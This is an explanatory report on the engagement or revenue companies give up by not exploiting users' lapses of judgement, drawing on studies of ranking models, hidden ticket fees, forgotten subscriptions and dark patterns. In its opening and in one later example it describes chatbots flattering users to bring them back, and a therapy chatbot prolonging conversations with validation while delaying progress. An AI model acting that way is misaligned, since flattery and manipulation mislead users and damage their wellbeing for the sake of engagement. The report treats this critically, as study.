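# What companies lose by refusing to exploit users' irrational behaviour

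## What the performance penalty is and how it is measured

The performance penalty is the share of engagement or revenue that a company gives up when it builds a product around what users want on reflection, instead of exploiting behaviour they would not endorse. Suppose a user shows a chatbot her business plan. The company can train the chatbot to praise the plan, which makes her enjoy the conversation and return more often, or to point out that the plan loses money. If she would prefer the honest answer on reflection, but flattery would still bring her back more often, the penalty is the share of engagement or revenue the company loses by training the chatbot to be honest. OpenAI faced this kind of choice with an update to ChatGPT in 2025.

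AI companies call chatbots' habit of flattering users sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, defines it as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. Anthropic adds that such an answer may suit someone in the moment but harm their wellbeing in the long run.

Revealed behaviour is what users do (click, stay, return, pay), taken as evidence of what they want. Reflective preference is what users say they want when they consider the matter calmly and know the relevant facts. The two often agree. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, which gives no reason to doubt that she prefers chocolate. It contrasts her with a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. Surveyed workers rate such stock as less risky than a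 diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as taste. Exploitation means earning from a predictable lapse of attention, self-control or judgement that the user would correct if able, so it does not include selling a lot of ice cream to people who like it.

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by things such as time spent, sessions or messages. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given time, and churn is the share who leave in a given period. Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one or the other and recording what they do. Because the assignment is random, companies can attribute any difference too large to be explained by chance to the version itself.

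The choice of metric can determine whether a product change appears to have any effect. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live test of a retrained chat product with more than 4,000 users in each group. The share of users who came back within seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, but active minutes per user did not change.

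### The formula

Let B be the result of the behaviour-optimised version and R the result of the reflective version, on the same metric and over the same period. Then:

penalty = (B − R) / B

In an invented example, the flattering chatbot earns $125 a month per hundred users and the honest one earns $100, so the penalty is 25/125, or 20%. Reports often give the gap as a gain instead: the flattering chatbot earns 25% more, which is the same $25 divided by the honest chatbot's $100. The penalty equals the gain divided by one plus the gain: 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The two figures are close when the gap is small (a 4% gain is a 3.8% penalty), but if the flattering chatbot earns twice as much, the gain is 100% and the penalty is 50%.

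The penalty can also be negative. If the honest chatbot earned $130, the penalty would be −4%, and the company would have been earning less by flattering people.

A gain in percentage points can't be converted into a penalty without the starting level. A retention gain of 2.6 points is a relative gain of 26% if one user in ten used to return, but 5% if about half did. A penalty on one metric also doesn't carry over to another. When users spend less time on a site funded by advertising, the site loses money, but a chatbot with a flat monthly subscription may save money because the company pays for the computing power behind every answer.

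### Four comparisons that give different numbers

People who argue about the performance penalty often have different comparisons in mind, and the same chatbot company could get a different answer from each.

It could remove one exploitative feature, such as the notifications that call users back to a conversation they had finished. B is then the product with the notifications, and R is the same product without them. This is the cleanest comparison, but its result holds only for that feature.

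A company could change what its algorithm optimises. For example, it might train a chatbot on how users judge its advice a month later instead of on instant thumbs-up ratings, which would shift every answer a little. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied such a change for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They found that users did not prefer the political tweets chosen by the site's engagement-based ranking, and explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead. An audit like this can show that users' behaviour differs from their preferences, but to measure what the company would lose by following those preferences, it has to test the other ranking on users over time.

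Alternatively, the company could leave the product unchanged and give users a tool to limit themselves, such as a daily cap or a "be blunt" switch. The effect then depends mostly on how many people use the tool. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered about 2,000 American adults an app for setting their own screen-time limits, and use of the six targeted apps fell by 16% over twelve weeks. But the surveys had walked participants through setting the limits, and the economists expect the effect would have been smaller without that help. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the experience of people from eight platforms, reports that on most platforms at most a few percent of users touch the controls over what they see. A company can therefore offer a limit at almost no cost, even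 one that would be expensive if everyone used it.

Finally, the company could lose users to a rival that still flatters them. An A/B test measures part of this loss, because users who get the honest version can already leave for a competitor. It doesn't measure the loss of people who never sign up, or the effect of the competitor's response. Unlike the other losses, this one depends on what other companies do. If every chatbot maker had to be honest, most of it would disappear, but any loss from people wanting to chat less would remain.

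### Why the length of a test matters

Most companies decide after a short experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. In their view, effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

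The experts named three exceptions where reversals are more common: changes to signals of content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing tests. The first two are close to this report's subject, so the reassuring average may be a poor guide to the performance penalty. Systematic public evidence is also scarce, because long tests are expensive and companies reserve them for unusual changes.

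In several of the known reversals, the exploitative version performs better at first but worse later. YouTube began ranking videos it considered "trashy" lower. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group that kept the old ranking. Facebook ran the opposite test, removing some quality terms, chiefly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases a short test would have shown a small penalty for quality, and a long test would have shown a gain. This is only indirect evidence of what users prefer on reflection, because YouTube used its own classifiers, rather than users' judgments, to identify trashy videos.

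The most likely mechanism is a slow loss of trust. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, which looks like engagement on some metrics. Then they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The reverse happened when Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but the company's data scientists kept the test running for a year, and one of them recounts in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that by the end these users were using Facebook more.

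Novelty can also temporarily inflate the results of whichever version is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) defines the novelty effect as a desire to use new technology that tends to diminish over time. At Pinterest, a change to the app's badges raised the number of daily active users (the different people who open a product on a given day) by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. An early measurement therefore made the lasting gain look nearly three times as large as it was.

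A short test can understate the penalty too. The experts estimate that a change in what a social media feed shows takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds exponentially towards its final level, only 28% of it is visible on day 14. Habit can also hide part of the penalty, because people who have used a flattering chatbot for a year may at first keep using an honest one out of habit, and their use may keep falling as the habit fades.

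Movement between products makes the penalty even harder to measure. A user who sends fewer messages may have switched to a rival or gone to bed earlier, and a company can't tell which from its own logs. Short tests also over-represent heavy users and miss anyone who did not open the product during the test.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google's advertising team isolated slow changes in users from everything else that shifts over several months. The team showed two groups different amounts or qualities of advertising for a long period, then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learnt in the meantime, such as to ignore ads. The team concluded that showing more ads is misguided over the long run, even though it can look profitable in a short test. Google cut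 the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says had a positive effect on the business. Even a two-month test can be too short to measure such changes. On the internet radio service Pandora, some effects of heavier advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### How researchers find out what users want on reflection

Both B and R in the formula have to be measured from behaviour, because what people say they will do is a poor substitute. In a company survey that Beshears and colleagues cite, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Similarly, a user who says she would abandon a flattering chatbot may well still be using it next year. Her answer is still useful for deciding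 which version of the product should count as the reflective one.

The simplest method is to ask users what they want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that about 40% of their participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change. Platforms also ask about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the answers depend on the wording, and that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can produce quite different results. Platforms survey users about only a small fraction of posts and predict the answers for the rest. At one platform, these predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2, so a feed meant to follow what users say they value may be following a poor prediction of it.

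A newer approach asks users the question in the feed as they scroll. Participants who tried *Compass* (2026), one such system, described themselves as more reflective and did not find that it spoiled the casual feel of browsing. For content they had asked to avoid, however, the system did not do significantly better than a simpler set of controls, either in matching the feed to their wishes or in watch time.

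Answers are more credible when money is at stake. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the limits took effect the next day, so participants were restricting their own future use, and on average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Other economists have shown that people sometimes accept such offers to please the experimenter, or more or less at random. Allcott and colleagues reply that 78% of their participants set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Participants who used the limits more also showed more signs of a self-control problem on other measures, which is hard to explain by a wish to please the experimenter.

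Researchers can also ask people whether they regret what they did, although someone who has just spent an evening watching videos may judge it more harshly than she will in a week. Or they can track how people's behaviour changes with experience. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee lowers the chance of paying it again the next month by a third, which suggests that the early fees were mistakes rather than the price of a service people wanted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, and Raghavan (2022) draws practical tests from this idea in his summary of the paper. How often someone returns may be better evidence of her considered view than how long she stays. If she watches much less of something once autoplay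 is off, impulse was probably driving some of her viewing.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

One objection to all this is that outsiders are overruling people's choices and calling the result "what they really want". The economist Robert Sugden raised this objection to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "nudge" programme, which redesigns choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) argues that the programme's defenders have no independent test of what is an error. Sugden imagines a cafeteria customer, Jane, who knows the dietary advice and eats cake anyway, and he lists eight explanations she might give. Only one admits to a failure of self-control. In others, she says that a very long life does not appeal to her or that experts keep changing their minds. Sugden guesses that most people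 would choose explanations like these. If so, an observer who calls the cake a mistake is substituting his own judgement for hers.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts the word paternalism but limits it to means. A satellite navigation device, for example, is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver still picks the destination. Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed that they did. This is thin support because the question opened by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, and because people can admit to one in some part of life without wanting a company to act on it. Sugden (2017) did not withdraw his objection.

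Sunstein concedes that there are harder cases, in which people have no settled preference until the design gives them one. For example, when Meta users had to switch on an option to hide the count of likes, 0.72% did so, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure clearly shows how many users would want the counts hidden on reflection.

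The objection has less force against measuring the performance penalty than against imposing it. Someone can calculate what a company would lose by making its chatbot honest without forcing honesty on anybody, and a company that chooses flattery has also made a choice on its users' behalf. But the calculation needs a defensible R. Beshears and colleagues offer a workable rule, which they wrote for governments: advise people only where several different measures of their interests agree, leave them free to ignore the advice, and stay out where the measures conflict. Blunt criticism passes that test for a user who asks for it, pays for it and is glad of it a month later. Hiding like counts does not pass, so a company that hid them could not fairly count the lost engagement as a result of respecting its users' wishes.

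## A model of users who click on what they later regret

In a 2024 paper in *Management Science*, Kleinberg and colleagues modelled mathematically how a company can make its users worse off by giving them more of what they consume. The company in the model wants happy users, but it sees only how long they stay, and it takes a longer stay as a sign of a better product. The researchers compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

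### The two selves

The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Two selves share control over whether she continues. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts only to the item in front of her. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead, and in the model, its preferences are what she actually wants. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she continues.

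Four quantities determine what happens:

- **p, moreishness**, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and so pulls her on to the next.
- **q, span**, is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once its interest runs out, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- **v̄, value**, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
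- **W, the outside option**, is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.

### Engagement and welfare

A session has two phases. In the first, the user's system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, which is 2 items if q is 0.5 and 5 if q is 0.8. For each item, she gains v̄ and gives up W, so the phase adds (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) to her welfare. System 1 makes no difference in this phase, because she would continue without it.

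In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. If the last item she wanted had no such appeal, she leaves at once. On average she stays for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives her expected engagement T, in items per session, and her expected welfare S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

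S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Before she opens the app, system 2 works out S. If S is negative, she stays away, and engagement and welfare are zero. Rearranging the formula shows that she visits as long as the total value of the items she wants, v̄/(1 − q), is at least W × T, the value of all the time she will spend.

### Identical sessions, different welfare

An invented product has W = 1, v̄ = 4, and p = q = 0.5. The user wants two items and stays for one more, so her welfare is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The company then tries two changes. One raises q to 0.8 by holding her interest for longer, for example with cookery videos that each build on the last. The other raises p to 0.8 by making the videos harder to stop watching, perhaps with a cliffhanger at the end of each.

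| Version | p | q | Items she wants | Extra items | Engagement T | Welfare S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Longer interest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Both changes double the length of a session, so they look equally successful to the company. But the first nearly triples the user's welfare, and the second cuts it by more than half. Collecting more data on session lengths would not help the company tell the changes apart, because in the model swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged.

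Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it either is more moreish than the best content or has a longer span but a lower value per item. The second case can occur without any lapse of self-control. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. Suppose the short video is worth 6 to the user, each of four videos in the series is worth 2, and the time she spends on each video is worth 1. She gains 5 from the short video and 4 from the series, but the series keeps her four times as long.

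Moreishness isn't always bad either, because gripping content is often more enjoyable. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p, while q stays at 0.5. The user's welfare is then 4 with no moreishness, peaks at 5 when p is 0.5, and falls to zero when p reaches about 0.88. A company that removed everything gripping from this product would make its users worse off, though less so than one that maximised engagement.

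### When the penalty is positive, zero or negative

In the model, the performance penalty is the gap in engagement between the content that maximises T and the content that maximises S. It is zero when the same content maximises both, as when the company can only make the user's interest last longer. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, users lose little when the company maximises engagement.

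The penalty is positive when the company can raise moreishness alone. Starting from the original product in the table, a company that maximises engagement can raise p to 6/7, about 0.86, before the user stops visiting. Sessions then last 8 items instead of 3, so the penalty for staying with the original is 62.5%. At that point the user's welfare is zero, and she is indifferent between visiting and staying away.

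If the company raises p further, to 0.9, the user expects to lose 3 on each visit, so she stops visiting and engagement falls to zero. The researchers call this going "cold turkey". Her sessions had been getting longer until she quit, so the company had no warning in its session data.

A company that correctly maximised total engagement over a fixed set of content could never face a negative penalty, since nothing else it could offer would get more engagement. A negative penalty means that it has made a mistake, and the easiest one to make is to look only at the people who still visit. Suppose there are 100 users, some with W = 1 and others, who have better things to do, with W = 2. The original product attracts all of them and gets 300 items of engagement. The version that is harder to put down keeps only the users with W = 1, who consume 6 items each:

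- If 60 users have W = 1, it gets 360 items, and the penalty for choosing the original is 17%.
- If 50 do, both versions get 300 items, and the penalty is zero.
- If 40 do, it gets 240 items, and the penalty is −25%.

In all three cases, the average session among people who still visit has doubled. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies also track how many people visit. But a short A/B test may end before that number changes. If nobody had yet changed their habits, the moreish version would get 600 items against 300.

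### What autoplay, breaks and surveys can reveal

Design features change the same parameters as content does. Autoplay raises p, because the next video starts before system 2 can intervene. A suggested break lowers it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, since it does not satisfy the user's interest in the content. They also show that a mixed feed behaves like the weighted average of its parts, which makes the effect of adding breaks easy to calculate.

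Suppose the company replaces one item in five with a break that takes as long as a video, has no value or appeal, and leaves the user's interest intact. In the version that is harder to put down, she watches 3.4 videos per session instead of 6, and her welfare rises from 2 to 3.7. In the version with longer interest, she watches 5.5 videos instead of 6, and her welfare falls from 14 to 13.1. The break also helps the company tell apart two products with identical session lengths, because if many people leave at the break, moreishness was probably keeping them watching.

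Showing more recommendations lets system 2 find something better, but each extra thumbnail may also tempt system 1. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. A platform that maximises engagement therefore tends to show too many options, although the researchers construct an example in which it shows too few.

A company can tell the cases apart with surveys, which need much less data than ranking content does. It can ask users how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answer with how much they spent. In the table, users of both altered versions watch six videos, but they wanted to watch five in one version and two in the other. Or the company can ask how satisfied users were after sessions of different lengths, which shows whether long sessions are a good sign. In the model, average welfare after an 11-item session is about 27 for users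 of the longer-interest version and about −0.6 for users of the other.

### Do people have two selves?

The main result does not depend on the simplification that users have two sharply divided selves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models a single self who chooses among the recommended items and whatever else she could be doing. She chooses by a weighted average of each item's enrichment, which is what she wants from it, and its temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Her choices still diverge from what is good for her, because temptation counts for more when she chooses than she would like.

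This version also shows why recommending only worthy content fails. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, as a first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The best strategy in their model allows for the chance that the user might ignore a recommendation and do something less enriching. The researchers simulated 1,000 users on a platform whose items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives. Recommending what people would click on served them better than recommending the most enriching items, and the researchers' own method, which weighs both, did better still. A company that used a worthy but dull product as its reflective version would therefore overestimate the penalty, because users on reflection would not want that product either.

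The model also implies that the best recommendation for a student who should be revising for an exam may be something dull enough to send her back to her books. In that case, improving quality can't remove the penalty for the company, because she wants to be elsewhere.

### Do users see it coming?

The threat of users staying away depends on them correctly predicting how good a visit will be, though they don't need to know p or q. Suppose a user thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. She expects to gain 5 from each visit but loses 3, and she keeps coming back if she never learns. The company gets 11 items per session from her instead of none. With users like her, the company keeps benefiting from exploitation well past the point where a user with foresight would have quit, and the penalty for offering the original product instead is 73%.

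Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much foresight users need if they want to train the algorithm instead of leaving. The paper's model includes that of Kleinberg and colleagues as a special case. A user can refuse tempting items to signal that she wants something else, but she gives up some enjoyment each time. Where other users' behaviour keeps pushing the algorithm towards tempting content, refusing is worth it only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of steps must exceed

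r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is her reward from the content she prefers and r(a) her reward from the tempting content. If these are 1 and 0.8, she must look more than 5 steps ahead. If the tempting content is nearly as good, at 0.95, she must look more than 20 steps ahead. Users who are less patient than this end up giving the algorithm what it wants. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going with validating responses while delaying real progress.

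A signal that takes a little effort to send helps, such as a button that registers disinterest. If tempting content holds the user twice as long as the content she prefers, and pressing the button reduces her payoff by 0.1, the required horizon in the first example falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button works because it lets her show what she wants without giving up the item entirely. This assumes that the company uses the signal and that users bother to send it.

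Some field evidence suggests that people can manage their own temptation when an interface helps. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested three versions of a viewing app on 46 American YouTube users, who tried each for a week. One opened with recommendations, another with a search box, and the third let users switch between the two. Users of the switchable version generally reported more control, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals, even though they could easily have switched back on a system 1 impulse. The participants had all said that they wanted to change how they used YouTube, so they were probably more alert to the problem than most people. In the survey used to recruit them, about half of the stated goals concerned watching different kinds of videos, and only about a third concerned watching less. A model that measures regret by the number of surplus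 items therefore misses much of what these people wanted to change.

### All-or-nothing visits and unchanging users

In the basic model, a user either visits or stays away for good. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) call this unsatisfactory in *System-2 Recommenders*. In their model, each session can raise the rate at which the user returns. Moreish content gives a short boost that fades quickly, while useful content gives one that lasts. Because the two effects fade at different speeds, they prove that return times alone are enough to tell them apart under certain mathematical conditions. This would let companies solve the problem in the table without asking users anything.

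But the method assumes that impulsive returns fade faster than useful ones, which is what a company would most need to check. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their experience of the product. They also tested the method only on data they had generated from the model itself. Anwar and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by using film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate which films users were offered and chose. Neither test shows how large the penalty is on a working platform.

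Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit, so today's use doesn't change tomorrow's preferences in their model. They do consider a user whose enjoyment declines steadily during a session. As the content becomes more moreish, she plans to stop earlier because she knows she will overshoot. Her engagement then rises and drops in steps, so a company that increases moreishness gets some warning before she quits. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) goes further and assumes that long consumption uses up interest. If so, a company may want to suggest breaks purely to protect its own long-term engagement.

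### Rivals and creators

The single-platform model holds the outside option W fixed, but in reality rivals can change it. In one example from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive once its competitors' content becomes more addictive.

The stock of content isn't fixed either, because creators make what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement through quality or through tricks such as clickbait, which take fewer resources but annoy users. Users ignore content that is worse than what they could do instead, so creators who use more tricks must also add quality to compensate. The researchers found the predicted correlation between tricks and quality in a Twitter dataset.

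They also prove that a platform which ranks by engagement can end up with less engagement than one which ranks by quality. This would be impossible with a fixed set of content, but the ranking changes what creators produce, and they may put effort into tricks that could have gone into quality. The penalty can therefore be negative for a second reason, even if the company reads its data correctly. An ordinary A/B test would probably miss the lost engagement, since creators respond to the ranking that most users see, not the one in a small experiment. Users can even end up worse off than if the platform had recommended content at random. The comparison is idealised because the quality-based platform can observe quality directly, which real platforms often can't. The result also carries over poorly to chatbots, whose answers come from the company's own model rather than from outside creators.

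## Hidden fees and forgotten subscriptions

Models can show when a performance penalty should exist, but not how large it is. The most direct measurements come from companies that changed either the point at which customers saw the full price or what happened when customers forgot to cancel.

### Fees that appear at the checkout

StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events, charged buyers a fee of about 15%. Until August 2015 it included the fee in every price it displayed. Then, as an experiment, it showed a random half of its American visitors prices without the fee until checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the results, which cover several million users over ten days. Visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy a ticket, and the average visitor in that group spent 20.6% more. Showing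 the full price from the start therefore reduced revenue by about 17% (0.206/1.206).

Both groups paid the same fee and saw the full price before they paid. Visitors who saw lower prices at first were 19% more likely to select a ticket. Many of them left when the fee appeared, and they were 45% less likely than the other group to complete the last step. Still, enough stayed to raise sales overall. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats.

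Hiding the fee also led people to buy better seats. A 15% fee adds $30 to a $200 ticket and $7.50 to a $50 one, so leaving it out makes the expensive seat look like a better deal than it is. Buyers who were shown the fee late spent 5.4% more than other buyers, which accounts for at least 28% of the extra revenue.

Experience helped people only a little. Revealing fees late raised spending by 15% among visitors who had been to the site at least ten times and by about 22% among newcomers, so showing fees upfront meant 13% less spending by experienced visitors and 18% less by newcomers. After the experiment, StubHub began revealing fees late across the whole site. Buyers who had already experienced this during the test then spent about as much as buyers experiencing it for the first time, which suggests that the first group had not learnt to allow for the fee.

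There was also no sign that late fees drove customers away. People who had bought under late fees were 3.3% less likely to churn over the next twelve months, and among users who were logged in before the test the difference was close to zero. But everyone saw late fees from September onwards, so the two groups' exposure differed by only ten days. The comparison therefore can't show what a year of hidden fees does to trust.

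Part of the 17% may be sales lost to rivals. Ticketmaster and other sites also added their fees late, so a visitor who saw StubHub's full prices could find what looked like a cheaper ticket elsewhere. That loss should shrink when every seller has to show full prices, as the United States now requires for event tickets. In an earlier experiment, in 2012, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, but here too some may have switched to an option that looked cheaper, in this case another match.

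Hiding a charge doesn't always increase sales. *To Buy or not to Buy?* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, 2019) studied more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. Hiding the surcharge led more people to begin a purchase, but more also dropped out, so showing it early would have cost the cinema about nothing. One plausible reason the result differed from StubHub's is that cinema customers have usually settled on a film, while StubHub customers are choosing among many seats and find it tedious to work out the fee on each.

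### Subscriptions that people stop noticing

A subscription that renews automatically earns money from people who still want it and from people who have forgotten it, and a company's accounts show the same monthly payment for both. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, distinguished the two groups by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card.

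A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing. But when her card expires or she loses it, she usually has to give the company her new card details or the subscription ends. A new card would make little difference if everyone who was paying still wanted the service. The economists followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, between 2017 and 2021. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, and by about 8 points a month in the two months around a card replacement.

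Some of these people might have moved the subscription to another card. But spending on petrol and groceries soon returned to its old level on the replacement cards, so customers were generally still using them.

To estimate what the drop implied for revenue, Einav and colleagues built a model in which a subscriber has a fixed probability of noticing the subscription each month. If she notices, she cancels when it is worth less to her than it costs. The estimated probability averages 18% across the ten services, so she makes an active decision about once every five or six months. They then simulated ten years of revenue from these subscribers and from otherwise identical ones who noticed every month. Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87%, with a range of 14% to 230%.

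Four of the services, which the economists identify only by letter, show how much the result varies. The months refer to subscribers who would eventually cancel if they were fully attentive.

| Service | Chance of noticing each month | Months subscribed | Months if always attentive | Extra revenue | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% | 12% |
| E | 13% | 41.9 | 20.3 | 40% | 29% |
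| I | 5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% | 54% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% | 70% |

Service B has the largest penalty, even though its subscribers notice as often as average, because nearly all of them barely wanted the service when they signed up. Service I's subscribers are much less attentive, but its penalty is smaller because about a quarter of them would never cancel anyway. The average penalty across all ten services is 42%.

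The same data fit a different explanation, in which people notice the charge every month but put up with it because cancelling is a nuisance. Under that model, the extra revenue ranges from 17% to 259% and averages 120%. The economists think inattention probably matters more, but they can't separate the two.

These figures probably overstate what a company would lose. The simulation assumes that people who cancel never come back, but about a fifth of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more returned within the 25 months of data. No company can make its customers perfectly attentive either, and few customers would like having to renew every month. A more realistic reflective version would ask them every six months whether they want to continue. In the inattention model, this removes 45% of the extra revenue, so the penalty for a service with the average gain of 87% would be about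 21%.

The larger problem is that the study includes only people who had already subscribed. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. But he had also worked on an experiment that included people who saw the terms and did not subscribe.

### The readers who never signed up

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, worked with a large European newspaper that lets visitors read up to ten articles a week before asking them to subscribe. Between May and August 2018, the newspaper offered about 1.39 million of these readers a trial lasting two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. For a random group of readers, the trial turned into a paid subscription unless they cancelled, while for the others it ended automatically and they could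 renew with a click. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month. To cancel, readers had to phone, write or use a contact page.

Automatic renewal put many readers off subscribing. During the trial period, 35% fewer took out any subscription. Over the whole period, including the 20 months after the trial, 23% fewer did.

Those who did sign up behaved much like the subscribers in the card study. For several months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal spent up to 38% more days subscribed, because some had not got round to cancelling. Among a small group whose reading the researchers could follow, more than half of those still subscribed under automatic renewal never visited the site in the two weeks after the trial. The researchers estimate that a reader who wanted to cancel had an 85% chance of failing to do so in any month, compared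 with an average of 82% in the card study.

The advantage of automatic renewal faded as these readers left. By month 12, the group whose trial had ended by itself was spending more days subscribed, and by month 20 the difference was statistically significant. Automatic renewal had still brought in more cumulative revenue, by about 2.5 cents per reader, but from about month 16 that gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The groups offered automatic renewal brought in about 30 cents per reader in total (most readers never paid anything), so the best estimate is that the self-ending trial reduced revenue by about 8%, though the loss may be zero.

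Even this small gap did not appear in every version of the offer. With four-week trials, both kinds of contract earned about 30 cents per reader. With two-week trials at €0.99, automatic renewal earned 30 cents and the self-ending version 24. Miller and colleagues suggest that self-ending trials may serve the newspaper better in the long run. The trend supports this, but after 20 months these trials had not yet earned more subscription revenue than automatic renewal. Their argument also relies on other benefits, such as advertising revenue from a larger readership.

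Among people who took the trial, the rate of conversion to a paid subscription was 1,200% higher under automatic renewal. A newspaper that relied on that figure alone would have reached the wrong conclusion, because it leaves out everyone who declined the offer and those who let a trial lapse and later subscribed on other terms.

People therefore cancel about as slowly in the newspaper experiment as in the card study, but the penalty falls from around 42% to 8% or less once the people who stay away are counted. The services also differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of the newspaper's readers were prone to leaving unwanted subscriptions running, and that about nine in ten of those knew it. Only about 4% of all readers were prone to it without knowing, but they were the most likely to be caught and made up as much as a fifth of subscribers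 in the first months at full price.

The offer of automatic renewal also seems to have offended some readers. Once the trial was over, everyone could subscribe on the same terms, yet 7% fewer of those who had been offered automatic renewal subscribed over the next 20 months. The lost subscribers were disproportionately people whose earlier browsing suggested they would have read the newspaper a lot.

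StubHub's customers did not protect themselves in this way, probably because they had less information. The newspaper stated its renewal terms in the offer, and when the researchers showed examples to 101 people, 98 correctly identified the type of contract. StubHub showed its fee only after people had chosen a seat. A company that openly offers a contract likely to exploit its customers loses many of them at the start, but it can keep them by hiding the cost.

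### Mild and aggressive pressure

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested how far a company can push people before they object. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. In the first of two experiments, the researchers offered a sample of American adults an identity theft protection plan of doubtful value. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced mild pressure, such as a recommended "accept" button and extra steps to refuse. A third had to get through further screens, with enforced waits and a confusingly worded question, before they could decline.

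With no pressure, 11.3% accepted. Mild pressure raised this to 25.8%, and aggressive pressure to 41.9%. If the neutral version shows what users would choose on reflection, a company that respects that choice gives up 56% of the sign-ups it would get with mild pressure and 73% of those it would get with aggressive pressure.

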